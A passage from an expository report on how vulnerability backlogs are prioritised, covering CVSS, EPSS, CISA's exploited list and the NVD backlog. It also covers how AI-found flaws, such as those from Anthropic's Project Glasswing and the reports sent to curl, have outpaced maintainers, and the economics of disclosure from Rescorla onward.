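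Even the mediocre ranking does three times as well as doubling the staff. Bellis (2022), in *Here's How to Measure Your Organization's Exploitability*, reached the same conclusion from company data. He co-founded Kenna Security, which sold ranking software, so he had a reason to favor this conclusion, but it follows from the arithmetic when dangerous flaws are rare. If 50 of the 100 findings were dangerous, a perfect ranking would only double the number of dangerous flaws fixed, from 5 to 10, and so would doubling the staff.

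A realistic estimate is that attackers have ever used five in 100 published flaws. Estimates include 2%, in the first volume of *Prioritization to Prediction*, the Cyentia Institute's series of studies with Kenna, and 5.5%, in work by Jacobs and colleagues that Risk Based Prioritization's *Understanding Risk* quotes. These figures count only the attacks that somebody noticed, so the true share must be higher. Most of the remaining flaws resemble overdiagnosed cancers, which would never have caused harm if left untreated.

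The assumption about capacity is also realistic. The Cyentia Institute found that a typical organisation, large or small, fixes about one in ten of its open vulnerabilities in a month. A later volume put the share at about 15%, according to GRC Outlook. If an organisation kept fixing a tenth of a growing backlog each month, the backlog would eventually level off, at 1,000 for a team receiving 100 findings a month. But the researchers compared organisations of different sizes, so their result doesn't show that the same staff would fix more flaws if their backlog grew.

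Kenna Security (2019) found that half of the more than 300 organisations it studied were fixing fewer high-risk flaws each month than they discovered. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction* (2019) reports a median repair time of 100 days, with a quarter of flaws still open after a year. Organisations fixed flaws in Microsoft's products 15 times faster than those in products from Oracle, HP and IBM. The researchers advised software makers to make patches easier to install, which lets customers fix more flaws without hiring staff.

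### Severity scores

The oldest of the common ranking tools is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or *CVSS*, which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about how hard the flaw is to attack and how much damage an attack would do. Each answer has a number. In version 3.1, the basic formula for a flaw whose damage stays within the vulnerable component is

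$$\text{score} = 6.42\,[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)] + 8.22 \times V \times X \times P \times U$$

Here *C*, *I* and *A* measure the loss of secrecy, the corruption of data and the loss of service. Each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56, and a flaw that does no damage scores 0 overall. *V* is higher if an attacker can work from a distance, *X* if the attack needs no special conditions, *P* if it needs no account, and *U* if it needs no help from a user. The total is rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10.

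A flaw with the worst answer to every question scores 5.87 + 3.89, which rounds up to 9.8. Scores of 9 or more are rated critical. If the attacker must already have access to the machine, *V* falls from 0.85 to 0.55 and the score drops to 8.4, which is rated high.

This formula doesn't measure whether anyone is attacking the flaw, and it scores too many flaws near the top. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) cites research in which about 57% of published flaws were rated high or critical. Suppose 57 of the team's 100 monthly findings have such scores, including all five dangerous ones. If the team picks 10 of the 57 at random, it will fix about 0.9 dangerous flaws a month, only slightly more than the 0.5 it would fix without scores.

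Analysts also disagree about the answers used to score a flaw. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) describes a test in which two specialists independently assessed each of 69 flaws. They gave identical answers for only 8. A single different answer counted as a disagreement, even if the final scores were close. NIST replied that its own analysts train for months and check each other's scores.

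### Forecasting which flaws attackers will use

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its developers train a statistical model on records of past attacks to find which facts about a flaw help predict exploitation, such as who makes the software and whether working attack code is public. EPSS updates its estimate for every published flaw each day.

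FIRST, an international association of security teams that publishes both CVSS and EPSS, compared the two on 139,473 flaws in October 2023. Attackers tried to use 3,852 of them that month.

| Rule | Flaws to fix | Exploited flaws among them | Share of all exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 82% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 63% |

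The EPSS rule required about a twentieth of the work, and attackers exploited 65% of the flaws it selected, compared with 4% of those selected by the CVSS rule. But it missed twice as many exploited flaws, so an organisation that could fix 80,000 flaws would be safer with CVSS, though hardly any could. FIRST also tested its own forecasts against the kind of attack records it uses to train them, so the comparison is weak evidence about attacks that leave no such record.

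### The US list of exploited vulnerabilities

In November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began publishing a list of flaws that attackers were known to have used. A flaw can join the list only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy. American geneticists apply a condition similar to the last one when they leave untreatable diseases off their list of findings to report. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a binding order, normally gave civilian federal agencies two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number was assigned before 2021. An agency that could not apply the remedy had to take the equipment off its network.

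The list's weakness is that a flaw is added only after someone has been attacked. CISA estimated that attackers had used fewer than 4% of known flaws, but that they used 42% of those on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days. A two-week deadline therefore comes too late for many of the first victims, although it protects organisations attackers have not yet reached.

Most organisations have not managed to fix even a short list of flaws proven to be dangerous. A Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations, reported by CyberScoop, found that they fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws they had in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

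### From a score to a decision

CVSS and EPSS give a number, and a team still has to decide what to do about it. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, or *SSVC*, is a decision tree that leads to an action instead. In CISA's version, an analyst works through these questions:

1. Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or is attack code at least public?
2. Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
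3. Would it give the attacker partial or total control?
4. How much do the organisation's essential work and the public's well-being depend on the system?

The tree ends in one of four decisions: "Track", "Track*", "Attend" or "Act". "Track" means fixing the flaw in the normal course of updates, and applies to a flaw that nobody has exploited, that takes manual effort to attack and that affects a minor system. "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible, and applies to a flaw under automated attack that gives total control of a hospital's main system. Two organisations can reach different decisions about the same flaw, because the last question is about the organisation.

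In June 2026 CISA's *BOD 26-04* replaced its old deadlines with rules based partly on SSVC. The deadline now depends on whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is on the exploited list, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and how much control the attack would give. An agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria, and must also check whether attackers have already broken in. Other flaws have deadlines of 3, 14 or 60 days or can wait for the next scheduled upgrade, according to VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*.

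CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA examined, 1% of flaws needed fixing within three days and 60% could wait for an upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be common and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to comply with the directive.

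Agencies may also lack the information they need. CISA promises to publish whether attackers can automate exploitation of each flaw in its catalogue and how much control they would gain. In *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, Garrity, who works for a company that sells the missing data, finds this information for only 45.8% of the flaws.

### The US vulnerability database falls behind

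Ranking flaws also takes work, and a backlog of that work built up too. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, whose analysts add a severity score, a list of affected products and other machine-readable details to each new CVE entry. Scanners use the product lists to match flaws to machines.

The analysts generally kept up until February 2024, when NIST let their contract lapse. NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, that required processing about 6,200 entries a month, and NIST has never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 entries in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025.

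NIST (2026) blames its backlog on a 263% rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025, and says it processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. The inspector general blames poor planning, and found at least 21,000 cases in which NIST and CISA had both done the same work. Poor planning started the backlog, but better planning would probably only have delayed it. Even if NIST processed 5,000 entries a month, it would finish only 60,000 a year, and in May 2026 the inspector general projected that more than 60,000 would arrive by the end of the year.

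In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every reported flaw. According to ITPro, it now gives priority to flaws on CISA's list of those known to be exploited, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software an executive order defines as critical. NIST moved the backlogged entries from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". Coverity's customers had done much the same when they recorded their old bugs and fixed only new ones.

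NIST still has difficulty with the smaller task. In *Two Months In*, Bos (2026) counted 13,441 new entries in the first two months, of which NIST prioritised 8,342 and analysed 6,759. Some of the unanalysed entries had only just arrived.

### Known holes that stay open

Critics of ranking object that it leaves known flaws unfixed, and attackers can still use the ones that defenders rank low. CISA warns that attackers combine low-scoring flaws, using one to get into a network and others to gain more control, so a flaw that looks minor alone can be essential to a serious attack. Attackers can also read the published rules and look for flaws that defenders will put off. NIST admits that its new criteria may miss some flaws with a serious impact.

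Defenders of ranking reply that the vulnerabilities would go unfixed anyway. A team that can fix 10 findings out of 100 will leave 90 unfixed however it chooses, but more of those 90 will be dangerous if it chooses at random. A team can also revise its ranking when the facts change. CISA says it updates its list within 24 hours of learning about an attack, and under its new rules an agency can get a longer deadline by taking a machine off the internet, as Inside Privacy notes.

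This reply is convincing as long as capacity is fixed. It is weaker when managers use a ranking to justify not paying for more repairs, or when a software maker could make its patches easier to install. It also depends on attackers continuing to ignore most flaws, which they have done partly because building an exploit takes skilled work. If exploits took less skill and effort to build, more of the low-ranked flaws would be worth attacking.

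## What happened when AI began finding flaws faster than maintainers could fix them?

Most of the flaws stayed unfixed. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. Nobody had yet checked tens of thousands of other findings. Organisations that scanned their own code seem to have done better, because they had paid staff and could decide how much to look for. AI can also write patches, but this saves maintainers limited time because they spend most of it checking whether reports are correct.

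### Project Glasswing's first six weeks

Anthropic developed a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits for them. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Anthropic's security team reported that the model could turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. Anthropic kept the model from the public. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix its flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself.

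Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the first results on 22 May. The model had found 23,019 candidate flaws in the open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity. Few of those had been patched.

| Flaws rated high or critical, May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by Claude's own rating | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
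| Real and still rated high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The largest drop is at the first step, because people had not checked 4,450 of the 6,202 findings. Six outside security firms did most of the checking, which meant reproducing each flaw, judging how serious it was, looking for an existing fix and writing a detailed report. The checkers rejected 165 findings and downgraded another 493, which were real but less serious than Claude had rated them. If the unchecked findings are as good as the checked ones, about 3,900 of the total are both real and serious.

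Reporting was slow too, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws. The 530 also include some flaws that nobody had checked, because some maintainers had asked to receive findings directly from the model. Anthropic had sent out 1,129 unchecked findings in all, of which Claude rated 175 high or critical.

Anthropic gave three reasons why so few of the 530 flaws had patches. Its policy normally allows maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic's count left out those patches. It also acknowledged that its reports were adding to the work of overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but so early in the project, the average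 could include only flaws that had been patched quickly.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing details. Anthropic's partial answer is a public ledger. For each finding, it publishes a *hash*, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. The hash doesn't reveal those details, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. A match shows that Anthropic hasn't altered the finding since publishing the hash, but not that the finding is a real flaw.

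### The figures in November

Anthropic's public dashboard, updated on 2 November, covers flaws of every severity, so its totals are larger than those above (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the May totals still appear in an email to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and in eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*.

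| Flaws of all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by a reviewer | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an independent check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Maintainers had patched about 100 flaws a month since May. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to patch the rest, even if Anthropic reported no new ones. Many of the flaws are minor, though, and some will never need fixing.

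Anthropic also had a backlog. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws, leaving more than 31,000 unreviewed. They had confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers through this process. Some of the others were duplicates, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many that it knew were real.

Anthropic reported more flaws partly by sending them without verifying them first, which left maintainers to do that work. In October the company said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers who wanted them (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The November figure is lower because Anthropic found that many reported findings were duplicates and stopped counting them (Anthropic, 2026, *About this dashboard*). Maintainers had therefore received many reports of bugs that Anthropic had already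 sent them, and some of their effort was probably wasted.

The 90-day window explains less of the shortage of patches than it did in May, because the last of the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May passed that limit in August. In early September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches. Even if all of them were for flaws reported by 22 May, almost three-quarters of the 1,596 still had no known patch. Duplicates and unannounced fixes would account for some of these, but probably not most.

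### 217 fixes or 629?

A week after the November update, the security company VulnCheck published a much harsher assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In it, the researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger and reported that, since early September, findings had risen by 11,813 and fixes by 15.

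Both counts of fixes come from Anthropic. Poireault reports that the ledger lists 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 as reported but not fixed, for a total of 5,083. The dashboard lists 5,087 reported flaws, so the two sources cover almost the same set but differ on how many have a patch. The share fixed also depends on the denominator.

| Fixes counted | As a share of 37,966 candidates | As a share of reported flaws |
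|---|---|---|
| 217 (ledger) | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| 629 (dashboard) | 1.7% | 12.4% |

Maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about, so the right-hand column is a fairer measure of how well they are keeping up. The middle column shows how little of what Claude finds has led to a fix.

The higher count is probably closer to the truth. VulnCheck lists 442 CVE entries credited to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, and projects usually publish an entry only when they have a fix. Some of the 442 may come from Anthropic's other work, however. The same mismatch existed in September, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. By the dashboard's count, maintainers fixed another 208 flaws over the next two months, so it is misleading to say repairs had nearly stopped. Anthropic's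 glossary does not explain the mismatch, and the company had not replied to Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment when Poireault's article appeared.

Anthropic labels a finding in the ledger a "duplicate" when it matches another of its own, and "withdrawn" when the flaw was already known. Duplicates jumped from 2 to more than 1,600, which Garrity also took as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic held on to them. Given how Anthropic uses the label, the jump doesn't show that, though it does suggest that 37,966 overstates the number of separate flaws. Better evidence for Garrity's worry is that, by September, the ledger included 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

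Garrity's doubts about quality are better founded. Anthropic says that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, but that figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because normal use of the program never reaches the faulty code. Anthropic acknowledges this and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure. Claude also overrates severity. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

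VulnCheck knows of attacks using only 2 of the 442 published flaws, and Garrity argues that the danger was overstated. The low count is weak evidence for this, because Anthropic reports flaws privately so that maintainers can fix them before attackers find out. If that worked perfectly, there would be no attacks even if the flaws were dangerous. Both companies also have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells data that helps customers decide which flaws matter and Anthropic sells the models that find them.

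### Curl's year of reports

Curl used to run a *bug bounty*, which paid people for reporting security flaws. During 2025 it received more and more AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg's team ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 and left HackerOne, the website that had handled the reports. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that when curl returned to the site in March, the invented reports were no longer a problem. Ending the payments may have discouraged people from sending them, but the AI tools had also improved.

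Security reports kept arriving, and most now described real problems. *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes Stenberg's account from May, when curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was working longer hours than ever, and his wife had become worried.

Better reports take maintainers longer to check. They can quickly reject an invented flaw, but for a plausible one they have to understand the code, reproduce the problem and decide whether an attacker could use it. This takes the hours or days that Stenberg describes, even when the fix is quick. His slides quote an estimate by Contrast Security for a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. An AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including the cost of any fixes.

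The curl team brought forward its October release to fix one significant flaw, and fixed 21 less serious ones at the same time (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). By November, it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Stenberg rejects the advice to ignore anything written by AI because doing so would leave users exposed to the real flaws.

Instead, since 26 October curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Over 90% of recent submissions fall below high severity. Stenberg accepts that public reporting gives attackers a little longer to use a minor flaw, but says the main maintainers are close to their limit.

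Curl has also become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. AI tools try combinations of options that no real application would use, and report whatever goes wrong. Treating each of these problems as a vulnerability creates work for curl and for everyone who has to respond to the announcement, without protecting any users. Doctors reasoned similarly when they stopped taking biopsies of most very small thyroid lumps. However, curl can't dismiss every minor flaw, because someone who disagrees can appeal and have another organisation assign a CVE number.

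### Scans that maintainers ask for

On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which offers free scans to open-source projects that request them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company could not review its findings fast enough. The service emails its findings to maintainers without human review. Each report describes how to reproduce the flaw, and some include a suggested patch.

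Maintainers get some control in return. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they can specify what to test, which inputs an attacker might control and how to rate severity. They can also pause the reports or leave the scheme. Anthropic sets no publication deadline for findings that nobody has validated.

In early tests, professional testers examined 97 findings from 48 projects, all rated high or critical in severity. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He especially liked reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them immediately.

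Curl joined, and on 5 November received 45 reports in a single email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdict.

| Curl's assessment | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

These results differ partly because the testers saw only findings rated high or critical, whereas Claude had rated 44 of curl's 45 findings low and the other medium. Curl had also just raised its own standard, and people had already examined its code more closely than most. Claude had found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases, but it far too often called the problem a vulnerability. Curl's maintainers still had to assess all 45, and Stenberg says they may reconsider taking part if the findings remain this trivial.

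Opt-in scanning is unlikely to help the projects with the longest backlogs. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That restriction is sensible, because extra findings would add to an overwhelmed team's backlog.

### Organisations that fixed their own code

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, kept up with a much larger batch of flaws. In early 2026, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. Mozilla later found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's own code, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities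 in the three weeks after its launch. By late May, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

Anthropic attributes the difference largely to ownership. Companies fix their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers who must coordinate with whoever reported the flaw. Firefox is also open source, but Mozilla has paid engineers who know the code and can release a patch themselves. An organisation that runs its own scans can also stop when it has as many findings as it can handle. Facebook's programmers had likewise fixed far more bugs when the reports arrived while they were already working on the code.

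The comparison probably makes the companies look better than they are. Anthropic says how many flaws they patched but not how many they found, so the 2,100 could be most of the total or a small part of it. It also says that Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, but not how many Cloudflare has fixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) also gives the number fixed but not the number found.

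A company's repairs to its private code may also protect fewer people than repairs to code that many products share. One of the flaws Anthropic reported was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificate that proves a website is genuine, and so impersonate a bank. WolfSSL's maintainers have patched it, but every product that contains the library needs the new version before its users are safe.

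### Can AI write the patches?

The US defence research agency DARPA tested whether AI could find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, seven teams entered automated systems. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in widely used open-source programs. Together, the systems found 54 of these (77%) and patched 43 (61%), up from 37% and 25% in the semi-final a year earlier. In the final, they also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and produced patches for 11. The average cost per task was about $152.

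The AI systems in the contest repaired about four-fifths of the planted flaws they found, which suggests that AI repair need not lag far behind AI detection. But the organisers needed to score patches quickly, so they checked that the flaw could no longer be triggered and that the program still passed its tests. A bad patch can pass both checks, for example by removing a feature that the tests don't cover.

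Incomplete tests had misled researchers before. GenProg, an early program for automatic repair, appeared to fix 55 of 105 bugs. When Qi and colleagues (2015) examined its patches, they found correct ones for only 2 of the bugs. Many of the other patches deleted part of the program's functionality. Today's AI models are much more capable than GenProg, but a patch that passes incomplete tests can still be wrong.

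Some of the patches OSS Scanner suggested to curl were almost exactly what the team needed, but more often someone had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Only one report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Each fix may be quick, but fixing 41 real bugs at once takes time, and 11 were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote his account.

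Developers of these tools generally require human review of fixes. Claude Security suggests fixes, but SecurityWeek reports that a person has to approve each one before deployment. Google DeepMind announced a similar tool, CodeMender, in October 2025. By then it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and researchers had reviewed every patch before submitting it.

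Even perfect patches would save maintainers little time if assessing reports is the slow part. Suppose a report takes five hours to assess and one hour to fix. A flawless patch would cut the total from six hours to five, saving 17%, while halving the assessment time would save 42%. If Stenberg is right about where the time goes, a short report with a reliable demonstration of the flaw is more useful to a maintainer than a long one with a patch attached. AI now produces good demonstrations, which used to be one of the hardest parts of reporting a flaw. It is still poor at judging whether a bug is a security problem, and that judgement takes up much of a maintainer's time.

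AI also gives maintainers more work after a fix. As soon as curl announces a set of repaired flaws, researchers use AI to check whether the repairs missed anything and to look for similar mistakes in the rest of the code. This should make curl safer, but it leads to another round of reports.

### Slower reporting and more money

Maintainers who can't stop the reports can ask for them to arrive more slowly. Anthropic says it now considers a flaw's severity and how many reports a project already has when it contacts maintainers. Stenberg did something similar for his own team, entering the 45 reports into curl's public tracker over several days. Slower reporting makes the work bearable and lets a team deal with the worst flaws first, but it also leaves the other flaws open for longer, and someone else may find them. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026),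 however, cuts Anthropic's disclosure window for serious flaws from 90 days to 30.

More capacity would ease that choice. In March 2026, AI and technology companies committed $12.5 million to help maintainers with triage and repair, according to the Atlantic Council. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* reports $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations and a new fund with $35 million in Claude credits.

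Credits pay for time on Anthropic's models. Maintainers can use them to sort reports or draft patches, but also to find more flaws, which is already easy. Stenberg describes open-source projects in general as understaffed, underfunded and overworked, and notes that the number of maintainers is growing more slowly than the number of reports. Cash to hire people who can assess reports would help more directly, although new hires need time to learn a project's code before they can judge which bugs are dangerous.

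## Should a flaw be sought and revealed before a fix exists?

Searching for flaws and reporting them privately is usually worthwhile, even when AI finds them faster than maintainers can fix them, because attackers will keep searching and increasingly have similar tools. Publishing a flaw before a fix exists is harder to justify, because it alerts attackers as well as users. It makes sense mainly when attackers will probably find the flaw soon anyway, or when users can protect themselves without a patch.

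### Rescorla's case against looking

In 2004 the security engineer Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether searching for flaws made anyone safer. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw and tells the software's maker, who announces it along with a patch. Many users take months to install the patch, and in the meantime attackers can use the announcement to break into their machines. If the researcher had kept quiet, attackers might never have found the flaw.

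Rescorla turned this into a comparison of costs. Let *A* be the harm from attacks after a flaw becomes public, and *S* the harm that attackers do while only they know about it. Let *p* be the probability that attackers find the flaw if the researcher keeps quiet. Telling the maker reduces the expected harm only if

$$p\,(S + A) > A$$

The left side is the expected harm from silence. If attackers find the flaw, they first use it in secret. Eventually somebody notices, the flaw becomes public, and other attackers join in. The rarer rediscovery is, the more harmful the secret attacks must be for disclosure to reduce the expected harm.

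| Chance that attackers find the flaw too | Harm that secret attacks must do for disclosure to pay |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 19 times as much as public attacks |
| 10% | More than 9 times as much |
| 20% | More than 4 times as much |
| 50% | More than public attacks |
| 80% | More than a quarter as much |

Rescorla thought that attacks usually do less harm before a flaw is disclosed than after, because few attackers know about the flaw and heavy use would expose it. If so, disclosure is worthwhile only when the chance that someone else will find the flaw is above 50%.

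To estimate that chance, Rescorla looked at whether people were using up the supply of flaws. If a program has a vast number of flaws and people find them in random order, two people are unlikely to find the same one. Reports of flaws in an old version should then continue at a steady rate, whereas they should slow down if the supply is running out. Using a US government database, he found no clear decline in the rate of reports for versions of Windows, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux.

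He also tried assumptions that favoured disclosure, with people finding half of the flaws within about three years and all of them eventually. Even then, he argued, harm in the future is better than the same harm now. If people value avoiding harm 3% less for each year it is delayed, disclosure would be worthwhile only if secret attacks added at least 12% to the harm of public ones. At a rate of 12% a year, that threshold rises to about 52%.

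He concluded that the evidence did not show enough benefit from finding flaws to justify the effort, though he did not claim to have proved that finding them was harmful. He suggested putting some of that effort into faster patching. His conclusion did not cover research into new kinds of flaw, which might well be worthwhile. His formula also assumes that a patch is released when the flaw is announced. Without a patch, attacks after the announcement do more harm, which strengthens his argument against publishing.

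### Do old programs run out of flaws?

At least one operating system did slowly become more secure as its flaws were fixed. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter answered Rescorla in 2006 with a study of OpenBSD, whose developers give priority to security. The database that Rescorla used was a poor guide to a flaw's age because it often failed to list older versions that had the same flaw. Ozment and Schechter instead traced each flaw through the history of the source code.

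The 7.5-year study concentrated on flaws already present in the version released in May 1998. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the study and 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Finding the first half of the reported flaws took more than two and a half years. A model fitted to the data suggested that about two-thirds of the original flaws had been found by the end.

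Better dates may not explain why the two studies disagree, since Rescorla thought the errors in his data would exaggerate any decline. OpenBSD's developers may have searched harder than most. People may also have lost interest in the old code, which can't be ruled out because nobody recorded how much effort went into looking. A longer study makes the decline more convincing. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, examined 263 OpenBSD flaws over 22 years and 1,630 Firefox flaws over nine, and concluded that both programs had become more secure. However, new code was not necessarily safer than old code.

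Finding and fixing flaws can make a well-maintained program safer, contrary to Rescorla's more pessimistic scenario. But if a third of the original flaws remain after seven years, an attacker who needs only one still has many to look for.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Two groups published very different estimates in 2017. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research organisation RAND, drew on rare access to a private collection of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits used *zero-day* flaws, for which nobody had released a patch. They lasted an average of 6.9 years before the flaw became public. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws within a year of discovery.

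In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris counted how often a second party reported a flaw that developers already knew about. They looked mainly at flaws of high or critical severity.

| Software | Flaws | Found by at least two parties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

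These figures correct an earlier rate of 15% to 20% a year, published in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017). The group lowered the rate after discovering that some of the apparent duplicates in Chrome were cases where Google's own testing system, or one person, had reported the same flaw twice.

The estimates differ partly because the two studies examined different kinds of flaws and counted different events. Ablon and Bogart, in the RAND study, thought their collection resembled what a sophisticated government might keep for spying. Easily found flaws are poorly suited to spying because somebody will soon report them. About 60% of the RAND flaws were in closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. Herr and colleagues included serious flaws of all kinds, in open-source programs where many outsiders look for flaws to earn rewards. The RAND study counted a flaw from its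 one private collection only if it became public, while Herr and colleagues counted any flaw that two parties reported to the developers.

Both methods miss attackers who find a flaw and keep it to themselves. Herr and colleagues could also see second reports only until a patch came out, because people have little reason to report a flaw after that. Records are incomplete too. Two groups independently found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. The true rates are therefore probably higher, at least for software like Chrome and Android.

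More than 60% of the repeat discoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. This is partly because repeat discoveries are no longer counted once a flaw is patched, but a new tool or a well-publicised bug can also lead many people to examine the same code at once. Rescorla's assumption that people find flaws in random order is therefore doubtful. A critic raised this objection on a mailing list in 2004, saying that the flaws he found himself tended to overlap with those found by others. Rescorla replied that the question "hasn't received enough study".

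None of these rates reaches the 50% that Rescorla's formula requires when secret and public attacks are equally harmful. But they cover a year or less, and the formula uses the probability of rediscovery over a flaw's whole life. If outsiders found 5.7% of the remaining flaws every year, they would find 44% within ten years. Secret attacks would then have to do only about 1.25 times as much harm as public ones to meet the formula's condition. As Ablon pointed out, the choice of time period can greatly change the answer.

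A secret flaw can also be stolen, as well as rediscovered. The WannaCry worm, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, used a flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept for its own use until somebody stole and published the agency's tools.

### How disclosure windows work

Researchers who report a flaw privately often set a deadline. They send the developers the details, wait for a fixed period called the *disclosure window*, and then publish the flaw even if no patch exists. If a patch arrives in time, they may hold back the technical details for a few more weeks so that users can install it.

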